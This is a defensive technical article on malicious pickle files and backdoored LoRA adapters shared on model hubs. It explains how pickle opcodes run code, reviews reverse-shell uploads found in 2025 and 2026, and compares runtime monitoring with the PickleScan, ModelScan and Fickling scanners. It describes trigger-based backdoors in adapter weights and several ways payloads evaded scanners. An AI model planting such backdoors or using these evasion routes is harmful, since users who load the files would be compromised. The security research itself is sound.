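# Detecting malicious pickle files and tampered LoRA adapters in shared AI models

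## What a shared model contains and how a pickle file runs code

A malicious pickle file is a saved AI model, or a piece of one, that runs hidden code on the computer of whoever loads it. A tampered LoRA adapter is a small add-on for an AI model whose numbers someone has altered so that the model misbehaves when a secret cue appears in its input. Both spread the way harmless models do, through model hubs, websites where people publish and download models. The largest, Hugging Face, hosted more than 1.8 million models according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025). Training a model from scratch is expensive, so companies and hobbyists build on files that strangers have uploaded.

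### The files in a repository

A model on a hub is stored in a repository, a folder of files with a recorded history. Nearly all of the data is weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. A checkpoint is the file or set of files that holds the weights. Large models often need several files. One repository on Hugging Face splits its weights across four, with a small index that lists which file holds each block of numbers.

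The other files are mostly small. A configuration file records the model's architecture, such as the number and size of its layers. In kguo2's *finetune_demo*, a 22 GB repository, this file is 688 bytes. Tokenizer files hold the tables used to split text into the pieces a language model works on. Many repositories also keep `training_args.bin`, a record of the training settings that isn't needed to run the model. Some include Python source files for an unusual architecture. Hugging Face's transformers library runs those only if the user turns on an option named `trust_remote_code`, which gives some warning of the risk.

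Many weight files are pickles, and so is `training_args.bin`. Loading a pickle file is enough to run any code it contains.

### Pickle as a small stack machine

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A Python program holds a model in memory as nested dictionaries, arrays and custom objects. Pickle converts these into a string of bytes and later rebuilds them. The official documentation, Python's *pickle*, warns, "Only unpickle data you trust."

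A pickle file is a list of instructions, called opcodes, for rebuilding an object. Comments in the Python source code describe the file as a program for a very simple virtual machine. The machine has a stack, a pile of objects that instructions add to and take from at the top, and a memo, a numbered store for objects it will need again. It runs each opcode once, in order, until it reaches STOP, then returns the object on top of the stack. It has no loops, conditions or arithmetic.

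Most opcodes only put plain data on the stack, such as a number or a piece of text. Others can fetch, call or change Python objects, and those are the ones that matter for security. Four of the main ones are:

- GLOBAL reads two names from the file, a module (a file or package of Python code) and something inside it, and puts that function or class on the stack.
- STACK_GLOBAL does the same, but takes the two names from the top of the stack, where earlier opcodes have put them.
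- REDUCE takes a function and a bundle of arguments off the stack, calls the function with those arguments, and puts the result back.
- BUILD takes an object and some saved data off the stack and changes the object to match. If the object's class defines a method called `__setstate__`, BUILD runs that method; otherwise it copies the data into the object's attributes.

A function or class that a pickle fetches by name in this way is an import. Several other opcodes work similarly. INST fetches a class by name and builds an object from it in one step, and EXT1 fetches an object by its number in a registry that Python keeps. The table shows how the parts work together in a harmless file that calls Python's `print` function. It leaves out the usual opening instruction, which gives the format version and does not change the stack.

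| Instruction | What the machine does | Stack afterwards (top at right) |
|---|---|---|
| GLOBAL, with the names `builtins` and `print` | fetches the function `print` | `print` |
| SHORT_BINUNICODE, with the text `hello` | adds a piece of text | `print`, `'hello'` |
| TUPLE1 | wraps the top item as a bundle of one argument | `print`, `('hello',)` |
| REDUCE | calls `print('hello')`, and the word appears on the screen | `None` |
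| STOP | returns the top object to the program | empty |

Loading the file called `print`, so the user got back `None`, the empty value that `print` returns. A program expecting a model would presumably crash, but a file can also call a function and then rebuild a working object. In the demonstration in Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, the loader prints a taunting message and then returns the original data intact. A model can therefore load and work normally even if its file also ran other code.

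Pickle saves functions and classes by name only, so the loading computer must already have their code. This does not make loading safe, because a file can name `exec`, a built-in function that runs any text as Python code, or functions that pass commands to the operating system. Even fetching a name can have effects, since Python runs a module's top-level code when it first imports it. In source comments, Python's developers describe a change that came with version 2.3, in 2003, as the "abandonment of any pretense that it might be safe" to load pickles from untrusted parties.

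Defenders can use Python's built-in `pickletools` module to list a pickle file's opcodes without executing them. Because the instructions run in order, with no branches, a program can work out from that list most of what loading the file would do.

### Why honest models use the same instructions

Rejecting every file that contains GLOBAL or REDUCE would also block harmless pickled models, because loading them requires importing functions and calling them. For example, Infernaught's *test_adapter_weights*, an ordinary small upload, includes a pickled weight file with three imports: `collections.OrderedDict`, `torch.FloatStorage` and `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`. The last two belong to PyTorch, the library most people use to build models. PyTorch saves each tensor, or block of numbers, as an instruction to call `_rebuild_tensor_v2` with the tensor's storage and shape as arguments. `OrderedDict`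 is a kind of dictionary that holds the finished tensors.

BUILD also has legitimate uses, some of which access things outside the model. The Python documentation gives the example of an object that reads a text file line by line. An open file cannot be pickled, so the object saves the file's name and the line it had reached. On loading, BUILD calls the object's `__setstate__` method, which reopens the file and skips forward to that line. Loading the pickle therefore opens a file on the user's disk, as the programmer intended.

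In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) sort the sensitive opcodes into those that import, those that invoke and those that alter existing objects. An attack typically imports something and then invokes or alters it. Legitimate files rebuild objects the same way, so a checker has the harder job of judging which names a file imports and what it does with them.

### Safetensors, and how much pickle remains

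The alternative is a format with no instructions in it, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. A safetensors file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header, written in JSON (a plain-text format for structured data), lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The rest of the file is raw numbers. The format has no way to name or call a function, and loading a safetensors file cannot run arbitrary code, according to PyTorch's *Safetensors*. The format limits the header to 100 MB so that reading a malformed file cannot exhaust the computer's memory.

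The library that reads safetensors files can still have bugs. The security firm Trail of Bits (2023) audited it and found, among other things, that it did not check the positions in the header against the actual size of the data. The firm also found that the tool for converting PyTorch files to safetensors was open to arbitrary code execution. This is nearly unavoidable if the tool loads the PyTorch file in the ordinary way, because the pickle then runs on the machine doing the conversion instead of the user's.

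Safetensors is less flexible than pickle because it can store tensors but not custom Python objects with their own behaviour. A comparison table in the Safetensors documentation lists flexibility as a feature of pickle but not of safetensors. The table's author calls the comparison "probably biased", but a bias toward safetensors would not explain this result.

By April 2026, safetensors had become the default format for distributing models on the Hugging Face hub, according to the company's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). Pickle is still in use, however. Qin and colleagues collected 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found 10,125 files with any of 13 extensions that can indicate pickle. They confirmed most as pickles from Hugging Face's scan results and tested the rest, for instance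 by loading PyTorch files inside an isolated container. In total, they found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 repositories (9.3% of those sampled). The publishers included NVIDIA, IBM and OpenAI, and the most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues had reported a much higher figure, 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. Much of the gap probably comes from what each team counted. Kellas and colleagues included repositories of any age above a similar download threshold, while Qin and colleagues included only those created in a single year. Kellas and colleagues also relied on file extensions alone, which overcounts somewhat, since 580 of the files that Qin and colleagues suspected turned out not to need pickle. The likeliest explanation is that new uploads have largely moved to safetensors while older repositories keep their pickle files, often next to a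 safetensors copy of the same weights. Those older repositories still matter, because repositories containing pickle files drew over 2.1 billion downloads a month in the 2025 study, although many users will have fetched the safetensors copy.

### LoRA adapters

Many people who download a model want to adapt it to their own task, but retraining all its weights produces a new file as large as the original. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) avoids this by training only a small number of new weights. The most popular PEFT method is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*.

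A model's layers consist largely of matrices, or grids of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and learns a change to add to it:

ΔW = (α / r) × B × A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B is d × r and A is r × k, where the rank r is small. The constant α sets the strength of the change. For an input x, the adapted layer computes W₀x + ΔWx, so the adapter adds a correction to the original output. B starts as all zeros, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

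At rank 1, for example, B could be the column (1, 2, 0, −1) and A the row (3, 0, 1, 2). Their product is a 4 × 4 grid whose rows are (3, 0, 1, 2), (6, 0, 2, 4), (0, 0, 0, 0) and (−3, 0, −1, −2). Eight stored numbers produce sixteen, but every row is a multiple of A. Setting α to 2 would double every number in the grid.

The saving grows with the size of the matrix. In Raschka's example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it holds 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters for only some of the matrices in GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, and this reduced the checkpoint from 350 GB to 35 MB.

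A user can keep the adapter separate or merge it by adding ΔW to W₀ and saving the sum. A merged model has no separate adapter file to inspect, so anyone who wants to see the change has to subtract W₀ from the merged weights.

Hugging Face's library for these methods is also called PEFT. As Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* sets out, saving an adapter produces three files:

- `adapter_model.safetensors` holds the trained numbers, in tensors whose labels contain `lora_A` or `lora_B`. The alternative, `adapter_model.bin`, holds the same numbers as a pickle.
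- `adapter_config.json` gives the rank, α, the layers to modify and usually the name of the base model.
- `README.md` describes the adapter to human readers. The library does not need it.

The scaling factor α / r comes from the configuration file, so the weight file alone does not determine what the adapter does. Someone who edits α can strengthen or weaken the adapter's effect without changing A or B.

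A repository labelled "safetensors" may also contain pickle files, because the label describes only its weights. masud99r's *lora* has 126 MB of adapter weights in safetensors alongside a 5 kB `training_args.bin`, a pickle with nine imports. Terax's *testmodel* has the same arrangement, with ten imports. Neither repository looks hostile, and the imports in both are ordinary names from training libraries and PyTorch.

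### Code at loading, behaviour in the weights

These files can do harm in two ways. Code in a pickle runs when the file is loaded, with the user's own permissions, and can steal passwords or give an outsider access to the machine, as some real uploads have done. Altered weights change the model's answers, usually through a backdoor, which is behaviour trained into the model that appears only when the input contains a trigger. For example, someone could publish an adapter that summarises emails well but is also trained to report "nothing urgent" whenever a certain odd phrase occurs. The adapter runs no code of its own, and a user might not notice the backdoor for months.

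A scanner that reads pickle opcodes will find nothing wrong with that adapter. A safetensors copy contains no opcodes, and a pickle copy fetches the same three or so names as any other adapter, because rebuilding a poisoned matrix takes the same calls as rebuilding a clean one. Only the values of A and B differ, and no single value has to look odd. Checking the base model does not help either, because its files are unchanged and its digest, a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes, still matches the published one.

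A detector that examines only weights, in turn, misses malicious pickle code, because an attacker can add instructions to a file that contains an exact copy of a well-known model's weights. Worse, if the detector extracts the weights with Python's ordinary pickle loader, that code runs on the defender's machine before the analysis begins. Anyone who wants to run both checks on a pickled adapter therefore has to deal with the opcodes first, by scanning the file or by using a loader that refuses unfamiliar imports.

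## Malicious uploads: the reverse-shell models of 2025 and a LoRA file of 2026

In January 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face whose pickle files tried to give an outsider control of any computer that loaded them. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked either model as unsafe. ReversingLabs called the technique "nullifAI". *nullifAI*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's records of attacks on shared software, dates the discovery to February 2025, which is probably when ReversingLabs published its findings.

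### A reverse shell at the start of the file

Both files contained a reverse shell, which makes the victim's computer connect to a machine the attacker controls and attach a command line to that connection. The attacker can then type commands that run with the victim's permissions. Most firewalls block incoming connections, but they often let a reverse shell through because it begins as ordinary outgoing traffic.

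ReversingLabs describes the payload as "platform-aware", meaning that it checked which operating system it was running on and acted accordingly. It connected to an address fixed in the code. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) had already described a payload of this kind in a repository called `star23/baller10`. That payload started PowerShell on Windows and a Unix shell on other systems, and ran in a background thread so that the program loading the model did not have to wait for it.

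Zhao and colleagues noticed that this code resembled an even earlier upload, `baller423/goober2`, found by the security firm JFrog. One of the two nullifAI repositories had a similar name, `glockr1/ballr7`. The same people may still have been at work in 2025, or someone may have been copying them, but a name is weak evidence for either.

The payload sat at the beginning of the pickle stream, followed shortly by an invalid instruction. The broken pickle could not produce a working model, but the loader runs opcodes one at a time, so the reverse shell had already started when the loader reached the invalid instruction. The victim would have seen an error message and might well have blamed a bad download.

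ReversingLabs found the files with its commercial product, which unpacks model files and checks them against a set of rules. The files matched three rules, which look for pickle data that can execute code, create processes or open network connections. The company acknowledges that none of these capabilities proves bad intent, but the combination was unusual enough for its researchers to look closer. They reported the files on 20 January, and Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

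The two models seem unlikely to have caught many people. PyTorch normally packs a model as a ZIP archive, but these were compressed as 7z, which PyTorch's standard loading function does not open. Anyone who loaded one in the usual way would have got an error before any of the pickle ran. The repositories also did not imitate a popular model. Karlo Zanki, the ReversingLabs engineer quoted in CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable ‘pickles’*, wrote that they "look more like a proof-of-concept model for testing a novel attack method".

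### Why the scanner missed them

Hugging Face checks pickles with PickleScan, a tool that compares a file's imports with a list of dangerous ones. ReversingLabs gives two reasons why PickleScan failed to flag these files. The more likely one is their unusual archive format. The other, the broken stream, exposed a more general problem, which the researchers tested separately.

One test used a pickle that creates a small text file when loaded, and a copy of it with a fault just before the end. PickleScan gave the expected warning about the first file. On the damaged copy, it stopped with an error and did not report the dangerous function, although that function came before the fault. Python created the text file in both cases, and raised an error on the damaged copy only after the code had run.

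The scanner checked that the whole file was valid before looking for danger, whereas the loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, without checking the file first. Hugging Face has since changed PickleScan so that it also finds threats in broken pickles. A scanner that cannot finish reading a file should report what it has found and treat the failure as a warning. Malicious code may have run even if the model failed to load.

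A related gap appeared in March 2026, this time with a file that would load. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), an advisory on security researcher Hala Ali's website, describes a repository named `LQCTestingSpace/lqc_model` that posed as a version of Qwen2, a family of language models. The repository had been online for three days and had 108 downloads. Hugging Face's scanners showed either "No issue" or "Queued".

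The reverse-shell command was in plain text inside the file. The scanners missed it because the uploader had used an old PyTorch packaging format that PyTorch still accepted but they could not parse. Academic researchers had already published work on this weakness. Hugging Face removed the repository after the report.

### A LoRA repository that ran shell commands

On 5 May 2026, Ali reported another repository, `cgruzicka/test-lora-weights`. It contained two files, `lora_weights.bin` and `pytorch_lora_weights.bin`, whose names are what a user would expect of a LoRA adapter. Both were pickles. Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, describes what happened on loading them with PyTorch in a controlled environment:

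- The loading process started a shell, a program that runs text commands.
- The shell ran commands that print the user's name and identity, the computer's name and the version of its operating system.
- The code read `/etc/passwd`, the file that lists a Linux system's user accounts.
- It collected the environment variables, which are settings that programs inherit when they start. Developers often keep access keys for online services in them.
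- It made encrypted web connections to four outside addresses.

Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) reports that the repository was three days old and had no downloads when Ali's monitoring system found it, and that it was still online in September 2026. Ali's advisory uses the case to warn against relying on scanners that only read files, but the hub's own scanner had caught this one, so the Qwen2 imitation is a much better example.

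It is less clear whether this was an attack. The repository's name suggests a test, as Ali acknowledges, and a security researcher might also print the user and computer name to prove that code had run. But a demonstration does not need to collect every environment variable, and Ali judged the behaviour consistent with malicious activity.

The advisory lists data theft as a possibility, while the later paper by Ali and Case states it as a fact. Because the connections were encrypted, a record of system activity can show that data left the machine but can't directly show what the data was. The purpose of the four addresses is also unclear. Ali suggested they might be backup servers or infrastructure for receiving stolen data. However, Whisper Canon, a directory of internet hosts, lists an unrelated company's address for receiving automated messages at two of the four. This hints at a shared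 commercial service, which a tester could use as easily as a thief.

All the direct evidence comes from one researcher, Ali, who wrote the advisory and co-wrote the paper. The uploader's motive makes little practical difference to anyone who loaded the files. Ali advises them to delete the files, look for suspicious outgoing connections and replace any secrets that were in their environment variables.

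### How runtime monitoring works

Ali found both 2026 repositories with ModelShield, a system that loads a model in an isolated virtual machine and monitors the machine's activity. Ali and Case, a researcher at the Volatility Foundation, record system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. Code in a pickle can be disguised in many ways, but it can't read a file or open a connection without making a system call.

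The difficulty is that honest loading makes a great many system calls too. One call to PyTorch's loading function can produce thousands, as the library looks for graphics cards and opens its own files. ModelShield therefore tries to work out which of them came from the model:

1. It replaces the library's loading functions with wrappers that do the same job but first attach a tag to the thread (a single line of execution within a program) that is about to load the file.
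2. A small monitoring program inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, records each system call together with the tag. When the loading process starts another process, the new one inherits the tag.
3. The system compares the recorded sequence with 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. The pattern for a reverse shell, for example, is to create a network connection to an outside machine, redirect the program's input, output and error messages to it, and then start a shell.

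The patterns also require the steps to be related, because a model that reads a settings file and separately downloads something has not necessarily stolen anything. To detect theft, ModelShield checks whether the amount of data sent roughly matches the amount read, allowing for encodings that make data longer.

The kernel part uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs safely inside the kernel. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) compares it with ptrace, an older way of watching another program's system calls. eBPF is faster because it avoids constant switching between the kernel and the monitoring program. Ali and Case add that the monitored code cannot see it, which makes it harder for a payload to detect the monitor and hold back its malicious actions.

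In the Qwen2 case, the record covers four processes. Python read the file and started a copy of itself, which started a shell, which started the process that connected to the attacker's server. The tag passed from each process to the next, so Ali and Case could trace that connection back to the loading of the file.

In a test on files that Kellas and colleagues had collected, ModelShield flagged none of the 252 harmless files but missed 37 of the 84 malicious ones, a false-negative rate of 44%.

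| Why ModelShield raised no alarm | Files |
|---|---|
| The code only printed text | 16 |
| The code wrote harmless files | 4 |
| The code did something else without a harmful effect | 3 |
| The test machine lacked a package the code needed | 5 |
| The code worked only on Windows | 4 |
| The code was faulty or needed a file that was absent | 4 |
| The file was harmless and wrongly labelled | 1 |

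Most of these are not ordinary failures. A pickle that prints a message shows that its author could run code, but it does no damage. A company would probably still want an alarm so it could reject the file, while someone investigating thefts could ignore it. The missing packages are a more serious weakness. ModelShield caught all five files once Ali and Case installed them, but a defender can't know in advance which packages a payload will need.

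A payload could also wait for a certain date, input or type of machine and do nothing during the test. Ali and Case acknowledge this limit, which applies to any method that analyzes code by running it.

They then scanned 145,000 models that people had uploaded to three hubs between 25 March and 5 May 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, all on Hugging Face. This is weak evidence of how often users meet real attacks, because 35 of the 41 had no downloads and many had names that identified them as tests of a way past some scanner. Ali and Case count only two as real malware, the Qwen2 imitation and `test-lora-weights`. They recorded information theft only in `test-lora-weights`. Hugging Face's scanners had fully flagged six of the 41 at the time, including `test-lora-weights`.

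A check of 10,000 of these models shows why reading files and running them works better than doing either alone. Four scanners that read files without running them together flagged 565 models, but manual inspection found that only eight were malicious. ModelShield caught five of the eight. Of the three it missed, two crashed the loading library before their payload ran, and one read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

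Running each model takes a median of 12.3 seconds, compared with less than three for any of the four scanners. That is slow for one person checking a download but manageable for a hub, which can run many checks in parallel.

Ali and Case kept the system running on Hugging Face until 19 August and found 105 more malicious models, two of which they class as real malware. One of the two, which posed as a small language model, was downloaded 126 times within an hour of its upload. Automated programs probably made most of those downloads, since it is unlikely that 126 people found an unknown model that quickly. The 108 downloads of the Qwen2 imitation may not mean 108 victims either.

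### What gives a malicious pickle away

For comparison, the small, harmless pickled adapter described in the previous section had three imports: a tensor-rebuilding function, a storage type and an ordered dictionary. The 18.9 MB adapter files in *Deepakb26/HariSpecter* and *babusha/grid5* on Hugging Face have the same three, which are all that an adapter's matrices need. Hugging Face displays the imports beside each pickle file, so users can compare them with these three before downloading the file.

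Any further import in an adapter's weight file therefore needs an explanation. The same rule would not work for every pickle. The harmless training-settings files mentioned earlier had nine or ten imports, and a file of saved random-number settings in another Hugging Face repository has seven. The important questions are which functions a file names and whether a file of that kind has any use for them.

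Zhao and colleagues provide the best early figures on which functions attackers used. Their tool, MalHug, ran for more than three months in 2024 on a copy of Hugging Face kept by Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and covered more than 705,000 models. It listed each pickle's opcodes without running them, translated suspicious files back into readable Python, and traced how data moved through that code. For example, sending environment variables in a network request would count as a sign of theft.

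The researchers found 91 malicious models published between March 2022 and June 2024. Seventy-six used pickle or one of its variants, and the other 15 hid code in a feature of Keras, a library for building models. Manual review showed that some of the 91 were researchers' experiments that posed no direct harm. Nobody had a complete list of the malicious models on the hub, so the number MalHug missed is unknown.

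Across all the pickles, the tool counted 27 uses of `exec`, 23 of `eval` and 18 of functions that run operating system commands. `eval`, like `exec`, runs text as Python code, and loading a model's weights requires neither. The tool also counted 3,775 uses of `getattr`, which fetches a named part of an object. Hugging Face marked `getattr` as unsafe because code can use it to reach dangerous functions indirectly. Zhao and colleagues checked what these files passed to `getattr` and found no malicious use. A defender who treated every flagged import alike would have had to search thousands of harmless files to find a few dozen suspicious ones.

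The arguments passed to functions help separate the two groups. A pickle can name functions but not contain them, so an attacker usually has to supply the harmful part as text for something like `exec` to run. In `MustEr/gpt2-elite`, one of the files MalHug examined, the argument to a code-running function was a whole Python script. In the Qwen2 imitation it was a complete shell command. The arguments in a harmless adapter give the labels, shapes and positions of tensors. An attacker can encode the command so that a search for suspicious words finds nothing, although Zhao and colleagues had not come across this in models by 2024. A long unreadable string would still be out of place in an adapter.

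An operating system check in the pickle's own code is another sign of a malicious file. An adapter has no reason to make one, since its matrices are the same on Windows and Linux, but a reverse shell does because the two systems have different command lines. Both the nullifAI payload and the one in `star23/baller10` made such a check. A check that a monitor detects during loading is much weaker evidence and probably has an innocent cause, because libraries routinely look up the processor and operating system to decide how to run. Ali and Case therefore treat such lookups as suspicious only when something like an outgoing transfer follows.

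Network activity calls for the same caution, because a loading library may open connections for harmless reasons, such as fetching missing files. `test-lora-weights` made several connections, although loading an adapter that is already on disk shouldn't require any. Ali and Case describe an earlier tool that flagged individual system calls, such as connections, and left people to judge them; 84% of the models it flagged were false alarms. A defender can reduce the problem by downloading every file first, which rules out some innocent explanations for a connection during loading.

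A shell that starts while a model is loading is more suspicious than other new processes. Libraries start worker processes to share out computation, so the number of new processes proves little, but rebuilding matrices doesn't require a shell. Loading `test-lora-weights` started one. Of the 41 models that ModelShield found, 30 showed behavior in the class that includes starting shells and running scripts, and 14 showed behavior in the class that covers remote control, including reverse shells and suspicious outgoing connections.

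The Qwen2 imitation could also be spotted without security tools, by checking the size of its weight file. Its configuration file described a model with 24 layers, which would need about 300 MB of weights, but the weight file was only 10.2 kB, roughly 30,000 times too small. The same check works on adapters, because their size follows from the rank and the dimensions of the matrices they modify. The rank-8 example in the previous section would take about 131 kB for a single matrix, at two bytes per number, so a file of a few kilobytes can't hold the weights for dozens of such matrices. The check fails if the attacker adds the payload to a full set of real weights.

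## PickleScan, the scanner behind Hugging Face's warnings

Hugging Face uses PickleScan, a free tool that anyone can run on their own computer, to check uploaded pickle files. Most people who depend on it have never installed it and see only a label beside a file name. It missed the two nullifAI models because it could not read them properly. It can read most pickle files, and for those the question is how reliable its verdict is.

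### How it checks a file

PickleScan accepts a file, a folder, a web address or the name of a Hugging Face repository. It then works in four steps:

1. It finds the pickle streams. In a PyTorch checkpoint, this means opening the ZIP archive and looking for the small pickle that describes the model, which sits beside separate files that hold the numbers.
2. It lists the imports, using `pickletools` to read the opcodes without running them. For STACK_GLOBAL, which carries no names of its own, the scanner has to look back for the text that earlier opcodes put on the stack.
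3. It grades each import against two lists, one of names known to be safe and one of names known to be dangerous. An import on neither list gets a middle grade, "suspicious".
4. It reports what it found.

The project's PyPI page, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, demonstrates the scanner on `ykilcher/totally-harmless-model`, a repository whose weight file calls `eval`. The scan report lists the weight file, the pickle inside it (`archive/data.pkl`) and the import, and gives totals of one scanned file, one infected file and one dangerous global (another word for an import).

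PickleScan also returns an exit code that other programs can read, which is 0 if it found no malware, 1 if it found some and 2 if the scan failed. A company that scans downloads automatically needs to block files when the code is 1 or 2.

PickleScan checks the names a pickle file imports, but not how the file uses them. A file that imports `getattr` gets the same warning whether the file uses it to fetch a harmless part of a model or a function that runs commands. A clean result means only that the scanner found no name it flags in the pickle streams it located.

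The hub labels this result "safe". That wording probably matters, because Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, surveyed people who work with machine learning and found that security-oriented terms and claims strongly shape how safe they feel. Hugging Face is more careful in its documentation, where it calls its import check "not 100% foolproof" and describes its lists as a best effort. It does not audit Python packages to compile them.

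According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, every commit, or saved change to a repository, triggers a new scan, which can take a few minutes. A file with no label may still be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed. A single unsafe file puts a warning on the whole repository. Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation of malware or pickle scanning for user-uploaded models on Kaggle, another large hub.

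### Forbidden names, allowed names, or both

ModelScan, a free scanner from the security company Protect AI, has a list of forbidden names. Its developers credit Matthieu Maitre's PickleScan as their inspiration. Protect AI says ModelScan reads a file byte by byte, looks for known unsafe code and ranks what it finds from low to critical. It also covers several formats besides pickle.

Fickling, from Trail of Bits, has a mode for machine learning that hooks into Python's pickle loader, checks each import as a file loads, and stops the loading if an import is not on a list of allowed names. PyPI's *Fickling* says that users can add their own names to the list, but warns them to make sure the additions can't run code.

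The three designs differ mainly in how they treat a name that nobody has reviewed:

| Import | ModelScan | PickleScan | Fickling's machine-learning mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be safe | no warning | no warning | allowed |
| Not reviewed by anyone | no warning | "suspicious" | blocked |
| Known to be dangerous | warning | "dangerous" | blocked |

A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden names tends to miss attacks that use dangerous functions its maintainers have not thought of. Relying on a list of allowed names instead tends to raise false alarms, because harmless models import functions from hundreds of libraries. PickleScan's middle grade leaves difficult cases to the user, who often knows less about them than the scanner's developers do.

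In *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner*, Trail of Bits argues for a list of allowed names, because a complete list of forbidden names would have to cover practically every Python library. The company considers an import safe only if it cannot run code, read or change the attributes of objects, fetch further Python objects or start another round of unpickling. It examined 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories and found that most of them use the same few imports, so a short list of allowed names can cover most files.

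JFrog, which sells its own model scanner, takes the other side. Its *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that overly strict lists slow developers down and encourage them to switch the check off. JFrog prefers a list of forbidden names that a research team keeps up to date. Each company is defending its own product's design, but both objections are reasonable. How much they matter depends on how often each kind of scanner misclassifies real files.

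### The October 2026 audit

Qin and colleagues, who counted 9,544 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, also recorded the label that visitors saw on each one.

| Label on Hugging Face | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 5,840 | 61% |
| Caution | 2,998 | 31% |
| Unsafe | 21 | 0.2% |
| No result | 685 | 7% |

The researchers then used `pickletools` to inspect all 21 "unsafe" files and the 685 files without a result. They found no malicious behaviour in any, so every "unsafe" label in the sample was a false alarm.

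Most of the 21 were fine-tuned versions of YOLO, a family of models that find objects in images. Their files import `getattr` to fetch a method of the model's detection component. Because `getattr` reads attributes, it also fails Trail of Bits' test for a safe import, so a carefully built list of allowed names would reject the same models.

Qin and colleagues next ran PickleScan on the 706 files themselves. It wrongly flagged 177 of them, or 25.1%. Excluding files that PickleScan could not scan, the paper's figure is 25.4% of 697. The paper's breakdown by group suggests that two of the 177 were attack files the researchers had built for a separate test, which would leave 175 false alarms, but the difference is too small to matter.

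Qin and colleagues credit PickleScan with catching their two attack files, although it only reported an unrecognized import. The audit therefore seems to count the "suspicious" grade as a flag. Someone who acts only on "dangerous" would see fewer false alarms than the audit reports, but would have let both attack files through.

The sample covered only new and popular repositories, so it was not random. Malicious uploads are rarely popular, and most of those that Ali and Case found had no downloads. The results therefore do not show that the "unsafe" label is always wrong. For example, the hub had good reason to put it on `test-lora-weights`.

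The choice of the 706 files also affects the error rate. The 21 "unsafe" files were included because the hub had already flagged them, and PickleScan flagged them all again. It flagged 22.8% of the 685 files without a label, which is probably a better estimate of its error rate on ordinary harmless files. That estimate is still uncertain, since files that end up without a label may be unusual.

The researchers did not inspect the 8,838 files that the hub had labelled "safe" or "caution", so the audit provides evidence about false alarms but little about how many malicious files the hub passes as safe.

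Some files have no label, and the most popular of these, from IBM, had 2.6 million downloads a month. When the researchers ran PickleScan on their own computer, it read 98.4% of the unlabeled files. The scanner itself is therefore probably not why the labels are missing, and a likelier cause is how the hub schedules scans or handles errors.

### How ModelScan and Fickling compare

Qin and colleagues ran ModelScan and Fickling on the same 706 files and on nine attack files. They also tested all three scanners on PickleBench, the DITTO paper's own test set of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. PickleBench includes the files from the audit, so the two tests are not independent.

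| | PickleScan | ModelScan | Fickling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit: files it could scan | 97.5% | 69.8% | 98.3% |
| Audit: false-positive rate | 25.4% | 4.2% | 99.6% |
| PickleBench: files it could scan | 98.3% | 79.3% | 98.9% |
| PickleBench: false-positive rate | 28.7% | 4.9% | 99.5% |
| PickleBench: false-negative rate | 0% | 8.4% | 1.2% |
| PickleBench: average time per file | 0.21 s | 0.16 s | 0.25 s |

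The error rates cover only files that a scanner could read. ModelScan, which checks for forbidden names, raised few false alarms, and all of those in the audit were on the 21 files that the hub had labelled "unsafe". But it passed seven malicious PickleBench files as safe. Its biggest weakness was that it could not scan about three in ten of the audit's files. ModelScan has an option to list the files it skipped, and it returns a separate exit code when it finds nothing it supports. A user who looks only for warnings could easily mistake a skipped file for a clean one.

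Fickling flagged nearly everything. Qin and colleagues explain that its default list allows only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, while almost every model needs imports from PyTorch or a similar library. This appears to contradict Trail of Bits' own test, in which Fickling caught all the malicious files and correctly passed 99% of the harmless ones.

The two teams probably tested different configurations. Trail of Bits tested the longer list it had built for machine learning, whereas the audit describes a default setting with a much shorter one. The company's test was also fairly easy. It made the malicious files by inserting payloads into harmless ones from public Hugging Face repositories, the same source it had used to build the list. If the two sets overlapped, the 99% result is too optimistic. The true false-positive rate for models that Trail of Bits had never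 seen is probably well above 1% and far below 99%, but neither test shows where in that range it falls.

The nine attack files exposed a weakness that all three scanners share. Seven of the files packaged a pickle in ways that a normal loading function could open but none of the scanners could read. The Qwen2 imitation from March 2026 had escaped Hugging Face's scanners for much the same reason. A scanner with its own code for unpacking model files has to support every format that the loading libraries accept, including old ones that hardly anyone uses.

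The other two attack files reached a dangerous function indirectly, through Python's registry of numbered objects, so no import instruction named the function. ModelScan read both files and reported nothing. Fickling crashed because of a bug. PickleScan gave both files its middle grade, but only because they imported a module it did not recognize, the one that manages the registry. Its report did not mention the function that would have run. Still, the middle grade worked as its designers presumably hoped, since it drew attention to a method of attack that was not on anyone's list.

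### Keeping the lists up to date

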